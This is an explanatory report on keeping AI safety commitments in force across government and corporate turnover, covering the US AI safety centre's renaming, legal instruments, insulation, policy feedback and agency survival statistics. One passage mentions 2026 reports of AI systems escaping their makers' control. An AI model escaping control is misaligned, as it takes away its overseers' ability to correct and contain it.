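# Keeping AI safety commitments in force across changes of government and company leadership

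## What long-horizon commitments are and how they end

In November 2023 the Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute, a small Commerce Department office that would test the most advanced AI models for dangers, as former staff member Rob Reich recounts in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025). In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it new tasks, including guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

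A commitment is a promise, rule, programme or institution meant to constrain or continue action after its makers have left office. A successor is the government, official, chief executive or owner that inherits it. Turnover is any replacement of the people in charge. Durability is how long a commitment stays in force and serves its original purpose, so an office that survives only in name does not count as durable.

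An institution's "original job" can be hard to identify in practice. Carvao (2025), in an opinion article on the renamed institute, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation and speed. Yet the department's new list of tasks still included testing AI systems for cyber, biological and chemical-weapons dangers. Whether the institute has lasted therefore depends on what one thinks its job was. Durability is also not good in itself. Voters elect new governments partly to undo what the old ones did, and a safety rule written for the AI models of 2023 may need rewriting by 2026 even if a successor shares its aim.

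### Three kinds of turnover

Elections are the most familiar kind of leadership change and the easiest to prepare for, since the date is known in advance and the challenger has usually told voters which policies they would end. Joe Biden reversed major Trump policies by executive order on his first day in office in 2021, as described in the Congressional Research Service briefing *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024).

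Turnover within one government comes with no such warning. Two directors of the US AI centre left in 2026 under the same president. The first lost the post in April within days of getting it, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

Company leaders don't face voters or serve fixed terms, and a sale can replace all of them at once. When Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in October 2022, he dismissed the chief executive and within days was the sole director. A safeguard against one kind of turnover may not work against another. If a president gives notice of withdrawal from an international agreement and then loses an election before the notice period ends, the next president can cancel the withdrawal. But a notice period doesn't protect an agency when a minister replaces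 its head mid-term.

### Five ways to end

- Repeal or abolition. Congress voted in 1995 to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, which dated from 1887.
- Withdrawal. George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in 2002.
- Expiry. The federal ban on assault weapons of 1994 had a ten-year limit, and it lapsed in 2004 when Congress did not renew it.
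- Loss of funding. Congress stopped paying for its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 but never repealed the act that had set it up.
- Hollowing out. In February 2025 the new acting head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau closed its headquarters and ordered all work to stop, while the statute behind it stayed in force.

Hollowing out means leaving a commitment formally in place while removing its money, staff, independence or purpose. No single event marks it. In *Structural Deregulation* (2021), the legal scholars Freeman and Jacobs described how US presidents hollow out agencies by leaving them short of staff and without a permanent head, sidelining their experts, moving their resources elsewhere, loading them with busywork or damaging their reputations. Repealing a rule usually requires a public procedure that courts can review, and the next government can reverse the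 repeal by the same route. But if an agency has lost its experienced staff, the next government must rebuild it before using it. The law offers little help because the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make rules, exempts agency management and personnel from its rulemaking requirements.

Four years later, Freeman and Jacobs (2025), in *President Trump's Campaign of 'Structural Deregulation'*, judged that they had not been pessimistic enough. Their main example was the US Agency for International Development, where the administration reportedly planned to keep about 290 of 10,000 staff. They also said they might have been too pessimistic about the courts, because judges had already paused several of the measures. However, a temporary court order does not bring back staff who have found other jobs.

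Even with their typology, the signs of hollowing out are often ambiguous while it is happening. ABC News reported in November 2026 that officials had asked staff of the US AI centre to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money. The facts at the time were consistent with both views.

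### Who can undo what

When leadership changes, the legal form of a commitment determines who can end it without anyone else's consent and what happens to it if nobody acts.

| Instrument | Who can end it alone | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order: a president's written directive to the government | Any later president | It stays in force |
| Statute: an act of Congress | Nobody; repeal takes both houses and the president, or two thirds of each house against a veto | It stays in force unless it has an end date |
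| Annual appropriation: an act that lets agencies spend money | Either house, by refusing to pass the next one | The authority to spend runs out |
| Treaty: an international agreement that two thirds of the Senate approved | In practice the president, though courts have not settled it | It stays in force unless it has a fixed term |
| Executive agreement: a binding international agreement made without that vote | The president, if it rests on presidential power alone; otherwise disputed | As for a treaty |
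| Non-binding declaration | The president | The text remains, with no legal force |
| Company policy | Usually the chief executive or the board | It stays as published |
| Corporate charter: a company's founding legal document | Usually nobody; board and shareholders must both agree | It stays in force |

A president can issue an executive order quickly, and a successor can revoke it just as quickly. The Congressional Research Service traces one example through four presidencies. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in January 2009. Each reversal followed a change of party and came within weeks of the inauguration. Orders still have some staying power, because a successor has to take the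 trouble to revoke them. But an order may also fail to achieve its aim while it is in force. The prison at Guantánamo Bay was still open fifteen years after Obama's 2009 order to close it.

A statute is much harder to remove, but the US AI Safety Institute was not created by one. Reich says Congress never authorised or funded it; the Commerce Department paid for it out of what he calls "couch change", and Stanford University paid his salary. A secretary's announcement was therefore enough to redirect it. A House committee did not advance a bill to put the centre into law until June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

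Existing laws are hard to repeal because either house of Congress or the president can usually block the change, but the same power to block endangers funding that Congress must renew every year. Saturno and Lynch (2023) note in *The Appropriations Process* that yearly funding has been the practice since the First Congress, though the Constitution does not require it. Congress can also provide money for several years or until an agency has spent it. Once Congress has provided the money, the executive may not, with limited exceptions, refuse to spend it. The Trump administration tested that rule in early 2025 by freezing domestic grants and foreign aid. A judge blocked the domestic freeze and the White House rescinded it, but the freeze on foreign aid was still in place when Freeman and Jacobs wrote that February.

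Treaties are easier to leave than the two-thirds Senate vote needed to make them would suggest. The Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one, and *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023) describes how practice filled the gap. Congress ended four treaties with France by statute in 1798, and the two branches shared the power through the nineteenth century. During the twentieth, presidents came to act alone. When members of Congress sued to stop Jimmy Carter from ending a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court had the case dismissed without deciding who was right. In 2020 the Justice Department went further, declaring unconstitutional a law that required 120 days' notice before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights. The department's opinion binds the executive branch but not the courts.

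Congress can override a treaty inside the United States by passing a conflicting law. The country would then breach its duty to its treaty partners, according to the American Society of International Law's *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, so American courts try to read the law and the treaty as compatible.

Mulligan cites an estimate that more than 90 per cent of US international agreements are executive agreements. If a president made one on presidential authority alone, that president or a successor can end it alone. Lawyers disagree about whether a president can do the same when Congress approved the agreement. The Justice Department concluded in 2018 that Donald Trump could withdraw from the North American Free Trade Agreement by himself because no statute forbade it. Some scholars replied that only Congress may regulate foreign trade. A replacement agreement ended the dispute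 before any court heard it.

An agreement's exit clause, which says how a party may leave and after how much notice, can matter more than the agreement's form. The 1948 act that let the United States join the World Health Organization set a one-year notice period. Trump gave notice in 2020, and Biden cancelled it on taking office in January 2021, before the year was up. Trump ordered withdrawal again in January 2025, at the start of a four-year term, so the notice period would end long before the next presidential election. The delay therefore gave much more protection in an election year than just after one.

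Non-binding declarations impose no legal duty, though Mulligan grants that they may create moral and political pressure to comply. The standard example is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, from which Trump withdrew the United States in 2018 without needing a vote of Congress.

Company commitments span a similar range, but the weakest are easier to undo. A frontier safety policy is a company's published statement of which AI dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Unless a law or contract holds the company to the text, its leaders can publish a weaker version at any time. A charter is harder to change. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, most charter changes need a board resolution and a majority of the voting shares. These requirements protect a charter from a new chief executive, but not from a new owner with most of the votes, who can also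 choose the board.

This ladder predicts who can abolish a commitment much better than who can disable it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was near the top because it was established by statute and drew its money from the Federal Reserve instead of annual appropriations, but its headquarters still closed in February 2025.

### Why AI safety is a hard case

Many public programmes serve people who would notice at once if the programme stopped, as pensioners would notice a missed payment. AI safety testing has a weaker constituency, because its benefits are spread over everyone spared an accident, including foreigners and people not yet born, while its costs fall now on particular companies and budgets.

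A hypothetical example shows how this looks to a successor. Suppose that testing costs $10 million a year, the amount ABC News says the US centre receives, and lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident by one in a thousand. The expected saving is $100 million a year, ten times the cost. But the chance that testing prevents an accident during a four-year term is about 0.4 per cent, so about 996 of every 1,000 leaders who cancelled it would save the money without causing a disaster during their term. Leaders who kept it would have no visible benefit to point to either, because four years without an accident would also be likely if the testing were useless.

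Reich thinks the companies themselves gain from government testing, because they can say that they are not the only ones checking their work, and because it may help them if someone sues after a disaster. As far as he knew, no company had left the voluntary arrangement by the time he departed in January 2025. His account is consistent with OpenAI's request, by August 2026, that policymakers give the centre more money and support. But a company's interest in being tested is narrower than the public's interest in safety, because the company has less reason to want a test when a bad result would delay a product than when the test would reassure customers.

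The benefits of safety commitments are sometimes visible. Trump asked the leading companies for a voluntary safety pact in September 2026, after alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. Incidents like these can draw attention to the benefits of a safety programme in a way that its own success cannot. It is less clear whether this attention outlasts the news. In November the administration had still not said how it would monitor the pact.

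### What each kind of evidence can show

Direct evidence about AI commitments covers only the years since 2023, so evidence about which commitments last for decades has to come from other fields.

A formal model can explain why a leader who expects to lose office would constrain a successor, and under what assumptions the constraint would hold. It cannot establish how often real leaders meet those assumptions, or which of two opposing mechanisms is stronger.

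Estimating how long commitments last requires data on many cases. The usual measure is the hazard rate, the probability that something ends in a given period if it has lasted until then. If the hazard is a constant *h* per year, the share surviving after *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. At 5 per cent a year, half of a group of agencies would be gone after about thirteen and a half years, and 36 per cent would remain after twenty. Comparing the hazard in years just after a turnover with the hazard in other years gives a first estimate of turnover's effect. These estimates have two weaknesses. Governments choose which promises to make and in what form, so one type of agreement may last longer only because governments use it for promises that are easy to keep. And a dataset that records only formal endings will count an agency as surviving even if it exists only on paper, which makes commitments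 look more durable than they are.

Unlike such counts, histories can trace a programme through its budget fights and changes of purpose, and show whether a beneficiary or a legal clause was there before the crisis it is supposed to have survived. But they are a skewed sample, because people write long histories of famous survivors and collapses. A single history also rarely shows which of several causes mattered.

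The AI record is directly relevant, but in the United States it includes only one change of president since 2023. One transition is not enough to separate the effect of turnover from the effects of that particular president or of changes in AI over the same months. Some of the evidence is also anonymous, such as the report by two former officials that the centre's staff answer informally to the White House. The evidence also dates quickly. In a talk dated 11 March 2025, Reich could find no deliberate decision to cut or compromise the institute and hoped that its work would continue much as before. Twelve weeks later, the Commerce Department announced the institute's new name and tasks.

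## Theories of how a government can bind its successors

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that policymakers can have good reason to abandon their own best plan even if their goals never change and they know exactly what their actions will do. This is because the policy that is best to announce may not be best to carry out once people have acted on the announcement. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

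One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build houses. If people believed that the government would never build dams or levees there, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses stand, protecting them will be the government's best choice. So they build houses, and the army's engineers then build levees. Patents raise the same problem. The promise of a patent encourages people to invent, but once an invention exists, the public gains most if anyone may copy it.

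Even a later policymaker who weighs the whole future correctly has no reason to consider how expectations about their choice affected decisions people have already made. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stressed how surprising this is, since the problem arises even in a society of identical households. Kydland and Prescott proposed simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change. For instance, Congress might legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years.

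Turnover makes the problem worse because the successor may also want something different. The prospect of turnover can weaken a rule even before a new government takes office. AI companies deciding whether to hire testing teams for a rule that starts in three years will consider who is likely to be in government by then. If they expect the rule to lapse, they won't hire the teams. Few companies will then be ready to comply, so the next government will have little to lose by dropping the rule.

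### When a successor ends a commitment

A successor ends a commitment when its gain exceeds the cost of ending it:

*G* > *P* + *L* + *M*

Here *G* is the successor's gain, and *P*, *L* and *M* are the political, legal and financial costs. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) applies similar reasoning to Congress, arguing that an agency can stray from what the median member wants until that member's loss equals the cost of abolishing the agency. The successor's gain need not be financial. Alexander Hamilton warned in the Federalist Papers that new leaders often treat undoing a predecessor's work as the best proof of their own ability.

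Suppose a new government inherits an AI testing programme and values ending it at $60 million, including the budget saved and the goodwill of companies that dislike the tests. Bad headlines and angry allies would cost it the equivalent of $15 million, lawsuits and legislative time $10 million, and cancelled contracts $20 million. These costs total $45 million, so the government ends the programme. If its predecessor had signed contracts that cost $40 million to cancel, the total would have been $65 million, more than the government would gain from repeal.

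But the successor can also keep the programme in law and leave its posts empty. Suppose this secures $25 million of the gain and costs only $10 million. The government is then $15 million better off than if it had kept the programme running, whereas repeal would have left it $5 million worse off. The expensive contracts therefore prevent repeal but not neglect, and a durable commitment has to make both unattractive.

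A commitment also has to survive repeated turnovers. If it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each one, its chance of surviving eight is 0.9^8, or about 43 per cent. At 95 per cent the result is 66 per cent, and at 80 per cent it is 17 per cent. An 80 per cent chance of surviving all eight requires about a 97 per cent chance each time. The calculation assumes that every turnover is equally dangerous and that surviving one doesn't affect the next. Theories of durability differ partly over whether these assumptions hold.

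### Insulation

Insulation means design features, such as fixed terms or a separate budget, that keep political superiors from directly controlling an institution. Political scientist Terry Moe's influential 1989 essay, *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, explains why politicians use it. A group that wins power can design an agency as it likes, but the next group to win can legally destroy it. So today's winners write detailed statutes, staff the agency with professionals who will defend their own autonomy, restrict political oversight and give the courts a larger role. These measures also limit the winners' own control over the agency. Moe concluded that fear of losing power leads groups to design agencies in ways that nobody would choose on technical grounds.

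*Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and colleagues, 1989) argues that the danger to a policy deal comes from politicians who hold power at the same time. The House, the Senate and the president may all prefer a new policy to the old one, but each has an incentive to push the agency toward its own preferences later. Detailed statutes and mandatory procedures make the deal possible by limiting what each can do afterward.

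de Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, turned Moe's argument into a formal model and found that it held only under some conditions. Two groups, A and B, compete for power over an unlimited number of periods. In each period A wins with probability γ and B with probability 1 − γ. The winner runs its own programme and decides whether to overturn its rival's. A programme running alone is worth 1 to its owner and nothing to the rival. If both programmes run, each group gets β, a number between 0 and 1. Both groups value the next period at a fraction δ of the present one, and each will overturn its rival's programme forever if the rival ever overturns its own.

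Without any insulation, A leaves B's programme alone if β is at least 1 − δ(1 − γ), and B leaves A's alone if β is at least 1 − δγ. With δ at 0.9 and even odds of winning, both groups leave each other's programmes alone whenever β is 0.55 or more. If A wins 80 per cent of the time, A needs a β of at least 0.82, because B is less likely to return to office and retaliate. Close competition, which Moe treated as the source of the danger, can therefore help programmes survive, because the group in office faces a rival with a real prospect of returning. The unpredictability itself doesn't help, since a β of about 0.53 would be enough if the groups were certain to take turns in power.

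de Figueiredo then let each group insulate its programme the first time it wins. An insulated programme lasts forever but yields only a fraction α of its full value. A simplified version, which ignores discounting and the rival's programme, shows the trade-off. A group that doesn't insulate gets the full value only while in office, so it insulates if α exceeds the share of time it expects to govern. If α is 0.7, two evenly matched groups both insulate. If α is 0.4, neither does. When one group governs 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, only the weaker one insulates at either value. Moe's main examples fit this pattern, since they concern environmentalists and consumer advocates, who rarely held power. The weaker group's agencies then perform worse because of their protective rules, which may seem to confirm that the group was unfit to govern.

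In the model, nobody can remove a policy's protections. Lewis objected that in practice the election that threatens the policy can also bring in a majority able to repeal them. A new majority that can pass laws can remove a fixed term or a detailed mandate by changing the statute that contains it.

Lewis nevertheless expected insulated agencies to last longer, and his survival estimates for US agencies supported this. He attributed their protection to Congress's continuing approval. Legislators insulate an agency when they expect presidents to disagree with them about what it should do. In 1938 Senator Harry Truman argued that an independent commission should regulate the nation's waterways because transport "should be no political football". An agency that presidents cannot easily redirect stays closer to what Congress prefers, so Congress has less reason to abolish it. On this account,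 insulation would protect an agency much less if the president and Congress both wanted it gone.

### Policy feedback

A parliamentary government with a secure majority can usually repeal a protective law as easily as its predecessor passed it. Moe and Michael Caldwell argued, in work that Lewis summarises, that politicians in two-party parliamentary systems therefore protect policies by delivering benefits early, spreading them widely and organising the people who receive them.

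Policy feedback is the process by which a policy creates beneficiaries, investments and habits that make it harder to undo. Paul Pierson developed the idea in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), which compares Ronald Reagan's and Margaret Thatcher's attempts to cut social programmes. Both leaders were hostile to large parts of the welfare state but cut less than they had hoped. A programme's age affected how much they could cut it. Thatcher's government sharply reduced Britain's earnings-related state pension in 1986, when the scheme was only eight years old and few people had built up much entitlement. Reagan had far less success in cutting the US Social Security pension, which had paid monthly benefits since 1940.

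Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) argues that a reform lasts if it changes the politics around it, by breaking up the institutions that served the old policy and by leading companies and other groups to invest in the new one. Airline deregulation in 1978 did both. Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled fares and routes, and airlines rebuilt their networks around hub airports. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 lowered tax rates and closed many loopholes, but new tax breaks soon accumulated because Congress kept its power to create them and no strong group had a stake in keeping the tax code simple.

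The main objection is that feedback can also turn people against a policy. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, to cover very large medical bills, and charged beneficiaries for the expansion. Many better-off pensioners already had similar cover and resented paying. Congress repealed most of the expansion the following year. The supporters a policy creates may also defend their own interests instead of its purpose. For example, a company that sells safety tests has a reason to fight for mandatory testing even if the tests find nothing.

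Feedback also takes time to work. If a commitment has a 70 per cent chance of surviving its first turnover and a 97 per cent chance at each of the next seven, it has a 57 per cent chance of surviving all eight. That is better than the 43 per cent it would have with a 90 per cent chance at every turnover, but most of the risk comes at the first. This is a problem for AI safety testing because its constituency is weak.

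### Veto points

A veto point is a stage where someone can block a change in the law. The United States has at least three, in the House, the Senate and the presidency, and the Senate's rules often require 60 votes out of 100 to end debate. Moe and Caldwell, quoted by de Figueiredo, thought these obstacles made enacted laws almost certain to survive.

de Figueiredo extended his model to cover this case. If a group must control all *n* institutions to change policy, and wins each one independently with probability γ, it gains full control with probability γ^*n*. With three institutions and even odds, each side has full control one time in eight, and power is divided the other six. A programme's opponents therefore get the chance to repeal it in only 12.5 per cent of periods, compared with 50 per cent if there were a single institution.

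De Figueiredo acknowledges that it is a strong assumption to treat control of each institution as independent, because a party that wins the presidency often also gains seats in Congress. If all three institutions always changed hands together, the opponents would have full control half the time and the extra veto points would add nothing. Lewis also cites his earlier finding that electoral turnover greatly raises the rate at which US agencies end, despite the veto points.

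Another weakness is that veto points block improvements along with repeals. The political scientist Jacob Hacker used the word "drift" for what happens when a law stays the same while circumstances change. The US federal minimum wage rose to $7.25 an hour in July 2009, and inflation removed almost a third of its purchasing power over the next fifteen years because Congress didn't raise it again. Its opponents didn't need to repeal anything. An AI safety statute that named particular tests could lose its value much faster, and a successor who disliked it would only have to block updates.

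### Planned flexibility

A commitment that can be adjusted may avoid this outcome. Barbara Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) argues that governments often do better with a fixed-term international agreement and a planned renegotiation than with a permanent agreement. Governments don't know when they sign how the benefits will be divided, so a permanent agreement could leave one of them with a bad bargain that it will eventually break, and a cautious government may refuse to sign at all. A fixed term lets them see how the agreement works before they commit for longer.

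Renegotiation takes time and effort, so the best length for an agreement depends on what the parties can learn from experience with it. Greater uncertainty about who will gain makes a limited term more attractive. If outside events make it hard to tell what the agreement has caused, the parties have to wait longer before renegotiating is worthwhile. Her main case was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to be permanent, while countries such as West Germany and Italy were wary of giving up nuclear weapons forever on uncertain terms. The treaty came into force in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

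However, a scheduled renewal lets a hostile successor end a commitment with almost no effort, because the commitment expires without a repeal unless its supporters win a vote to renew it. The US assault weapons ban lapsed in 2004 for this reason. A review that leaves the commitment in force unless the parties agree on a replacement is less risky, though it gives those who like the existing terms a reason to stall. Kydland and Prescott suggested another kind of flexibility, in which rules are slow to change "in all but emergency situations". But if the successor alone may declare an emergency, the exception can become a way to repeal the rule.

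### The case against binding successors

These theories treat the successor as a threat to a good policy, but in a democracy the successor is also the government that voters chose more recently. A long-standing doctrine in British and American law holds that one legislature cannot bind the next. Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011 allowed an early election if two thirds of the House of Commons voted for one, or if the government lost a vote of confidence. When the government could not get two thirds in 2019, Parliament passed an act by simple majority that set an election date.

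The US Supreme Court accepted the doctrine in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) but limited it in the same case. Land companies had bribed Georgia legislators to sell them a vast area of western land in 1795. Voters removed many of the legislators, and the next legislature cancelled the sale. The Court ruled that, despite the bribery, Georgia could not take the land back from later buyers, partly because the sale was a contract and the Constitution forbids states to impair contracts.

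The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule attacked the doctrine in *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* (2002). Entrenchment means passing a statute that later legislatures cannot repeal by their ordinary procedure, such as one whose repeal requires a 60 per cent vote. They argued that nothing in the US Constitution forbids it in general, and that legislatures already bind their successors by borrowing money, signing contracts and building things that cannot be undone. They saw entrenchment as another such tool, with similar uses and risks.

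Law professors John C. Roberts (not the chief justice) and Erwin Chemerinsky replied in 2003 that each Congress receives the same legislative power from the Constitution, so none can take part of it from the next. Otherwise, a temporary majority could keep governing after the voters had removed it. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport took a middle position, arguing that a legislature may require a supermajority to repeal a law only if it passed the law by the same supermajority.

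Governments constrain their successors all the time, as Posner and Vermeule point out. A debt or a contract usually does this by attaching worse consequences to changing course, but the people in office can still decide to do it. An entrenched statute can stop an elected majority from changing course even when that majority is willing to accept the consequences, which makes entrenchment harder to justify, especially if the statute passed by a narrow majority.

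The time inconsistency argument doesn't settle the matter either, because Kydland and Prescott assumed a single agreed goal. If voters have changed their minds about the goal, holding the new government to the old plan no longer corrects an error in its incentives.

Even people who share a safety rule's goal have to consider that the rule may be a mistake. Suppose a rule has a 70 per cent chance of being sound and bringing benefits worth 10 a year, and a 30 per cent chance of doing harm worth 20 a year. Locked in for 32 years, it has an expected value of 32. If a successor instead reviews it after four years, always repeals a harmful rule, and keeps a sound one with probability *q*, the expected value is 4 + 196*q*. Locking the rule in is then better only if *q* is below about 14 per cent. If the chance that the rule is harmful is only 10 per cent, locking it in is better whenever *q* is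 below about 78 per cent. How firmly to bind successors therefore depends heavily on how confident the rule's makers are in it. Because AI changes so fast, they have reason to be modest about details. They can be more confident that somebody should test advanced models than that any particular test is right.

### When successors exploit the rules they inherit

A successor may also keep an inherited procedure but use it for a different purpose. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models this possibility for governments that use AI in their own administrative decisions. An executive might want to turn a regulatory agency against political opponents while appearing to obey the law. In a traditional agency, many officials would have to interpret the rules selectively, and some might refuse or tell the press. If the agency instead checks its decisions with a language model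 and fixed criteria, the executive's staff can keep revising a decision until it passes.

The model has three stages. First, statutes and long-term investment establish safeguards that limit how many versions officials can submit for review, separate the reviewers from the people who carry out decisions, and speed up the reversal of abuses. Next, under pressure to modernise, institutions choose the scale *x* of AI-assisted review (the share of official decisions that pass through it) and its codification *s* (how standardised and repeatable it is). A larger scale requires more codification, because staff can examine only a limited number of borderline cases by hand. Finally, a democratic or autocratic successor takes over.

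An autocratic successor can break the law openly, which succeeds with probability *F*₀. Codification lowers *F*₀ because better records make violations easier to spot. The successor can also look for harmful actions that pass review. The probability of finding at least one that lasts long enough to matter is

*p* = 1 − exp(−(*μ*₀ + *ηxs*))

where *μ*₀ is the vulnerability that exists without standardised review, and *η* reflects how much officials can gain from repeated attempts. Stronger safeguards lower both. Democratic constraints fail if either route succeeds, so the total probability of failure under an autocrat is

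*F* = 1 − (1 − *F*₀)(1 − *p*)

Because scale and codification multiply each other, a series of modest expansions can push *p* past any level a government considers safe. Codification helps at first but can later do harm. The table uses Peterson's illustrative form, *F*₀ = *ae*^(−*bs*), with the example values *a* = 0.5, *b* = 3, *ηx* = 0.5 and *μ*₀ = 0.

| Codification *s* | Open violation succeeds | Abuse within the rules succeeds | Either succeeds |
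|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.42 | 14% | 19% | 30% |
| 1 | 2% | 39% | 41% |

Up to a codification level of 0.42, better records deter more abuse than the predictable criteria make possible. Above that level, most open violations already fail, so further codification mainly helps insiders learn what will pass.

Peterson also shows how a temporary push for efficiency can leave a lasting weakness. A later democratic government inherits a large system that is costly to rebuild. It may fix the worst parts but stop while *p* is still above the safe level, because the next repair costs more than it seems to be worth.

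These results assume that the institutions adopting the system act in good faith and take some account of who might inherit it, and that safeguards stay fixed while AI use expands. They also assume that each further step of codification deters less open abuse than the one before, and that clearer rules do not shrink the legal grey areas quickly enough to cancel the insiders' advantage. The threshold result holds for any formula for *p* in which vulnerability rises with scale and codification.

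The harmful effect of codification also depends on treating records that help outside overseers and standardised criteria that help insiders as the same thing. When Peterson separates them, better records always reduce the risk and more standardised criteria always raise it. A government could therefore keep full logs for courts and auditors while limiting how often its own officials can test drafts against the review system.

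Peterson has no data on actual changes of government, but the model makes testable predictions. After a new government takes office, disputed actions that pass review should be more common in agencies where AI reviews many decisions and officials get quick feedback on their drafts, and less common where AI only gives advice or a separate body controls the review.

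## Survival studies of government agencies

Many US federal agencies have closed, though political scientists long believed that government agencies almost never do. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman checked which US agencies of 1923 still existed in 1973 and found that only about 15 per cent had closed. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, pointed out that Kaufman's method leaves out every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. He followed 426 federal agencies that opened between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had closed by the end of 1997. The article gives this share as 62 per cent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 per cent.

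### How survival analysis works

The percentage alone is a poor measure of durability, because an agency that opened in 1990 had only seven years to end, while one that opened in 1950 had 47. The full lifespans of agencies still running in 1997 are also unknown, a problem statisticians call censoring. Survival analysis handles both problems by counting the years each agency was at risk of ending. Lewis's agencies existed for about 6,500 agency-years in total, so 251 endings give an average hazard rate of 3.9 per cent a year. At that rate, an agency has about an 85 per cent chance of lasting through a four-year presidential term.

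To find out what raises the hazard, Lewis used the Cox model, which medical researchers also use to study patients' survival:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …)

Here *h*₀(*t*) is the baseline hazard at age *t*, each *x* describes a circumstance, and each *β* is a coefficient the researcher estimates. For example, *x*₁ might be 1 if the presidency has changed party since the agency's founding, and 0 otherwise. That change multiplies the hazard by exp(*β*₁), which is called the hazard ratio.

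Each time an agency ends, the researcher compares it with all the others that had reached the same age. Suppose one of three ten-year-old agencies faces a president of the other party, which multiplies its hazard by 1.68. If one of the three ends, the chance that it is the one facing the opposing president is 1.68 ÷ (1.68 + 1 + 1), or 46 per cent, instead of a third. The researcher chooses the coefficients that make the actual endings most probable. The method needs no assumption about how the baseline hazard changes with age, but the researcher must assume that a circumstance multiplies the hazard by the same amount at every age.

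### What counts as the end of an agency

Lewis counted an agency as dead if the government had eliminated it and all its functions, or if its name, location and functions had all changed, even if its staff and some of its functions carried on elsewhere. By this definition, the US AI Safety Institute would still count as alive, because it changed its name and tasks but stayed in the Commerce Department.

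Some of the deaths counted under this rule look odd. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare counts as one, although two new departments took over its work. So do four narcotics agencies that ended when the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration, which gave supporters of drug enforcement a stronger agency. Lewis acknowledged that he could not separate such endings from hostile ones. He defended the rule by arguing that an agency's structure determines who can influence it, so even a friendly merger undoes what the founders designed.

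The rule overcounts deaths if the aim is to measure whether a commitment keeps doing its original job, because it counts a death even when the job passes intact to a new body. It also misses agencies that still exist formally but have lost the capacity to do their work. It would still have counted the US Agency for International Development as alive in February 2025, despite the plan to dismiss nearly all its staff. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, left out agencies that budget cuts had made ineffective, partly because they thought such cases were rare and often led to a formal ending anyway.

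Libgober (2020) finds that measured continuity is much higher under looser definitions such as Kaufman's than under formal ones, which helps to explain the gap between 15 and 59 per cent. He also quotes three other scholars who say that researchers in the field disagree about why agencies end, and sometimes even about whether they have ended.

### Changes of party control

Lewis's estimates support Moe's point that an agency is vulnerable once its opponents win power. An agency's hazard of ending was about 67 per cent higher if the presidency had changed party since its founding. The hazard was about twice as high when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress as under divided government, when an agency's defenders are more likely to hold one of the branches. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end in a given year as those created by the executive. Wartime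 reorganisation had a larger effect than any of these, multiplying the hazard by about 2.6.

A change of party in the House of Representatives made no clear difference by itself. It mattered when the presidency had also changed party and the new party controlled both. Lewis reported that this full switch raised the hazard by 236 per cent. His coefficients give the following ratios.

| Circumstance | Coefficient | Hazard ratio | Change in hazard |
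|---|---|---|---|
| House has changed party since the founding | −0.14 | 0.87 | −13% |
| Presidency has changed party since the founding | 0.41 | 1.51 | +51% |
| One party controls presidency and Congress | 0.56 | 1.75 | +75% |
| Extra effect when all three hold | 0.75 | 2.12 | +112% |

The three increases add up to almost 240 per cent, so the published figure apparently came from adding them and leaving out the House term. But effects in a Cox model multiply, and 0.87 × 1.51 × 1.75 × 2.12 is about 4.9, so the hazard is nearly five times the baseline.

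That baseline is an agency under divided government when neither the House nor the presidency has changed hands. An agency that began under one party's full control was already under unified government before the switch, so the factor of 1.75 applies both before and after. For such an agency, the switch multiplies the hazard by 0.87 × 1.51 × 2.12, or about 2.8. If its hazard had been 3 per cent a year, it would rise to a little over 8 per cent, and its chance of ending within a four-year term would rise from 11 to 29 per cent.

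The estimate is not very precise. When Lewis measured agencies' size by their budgets in dollars, which left 247 agencies in the sample, the extra effect of a full switch fell to 0.53 with a standard error of 0.43, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. But when Carpenter and Lewis reanalysed a corrected version of the data without temporary agencies, their coefficients implied that a full switch multiplies the hazard by about 3.5.

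### Whether insulated agencies last longer

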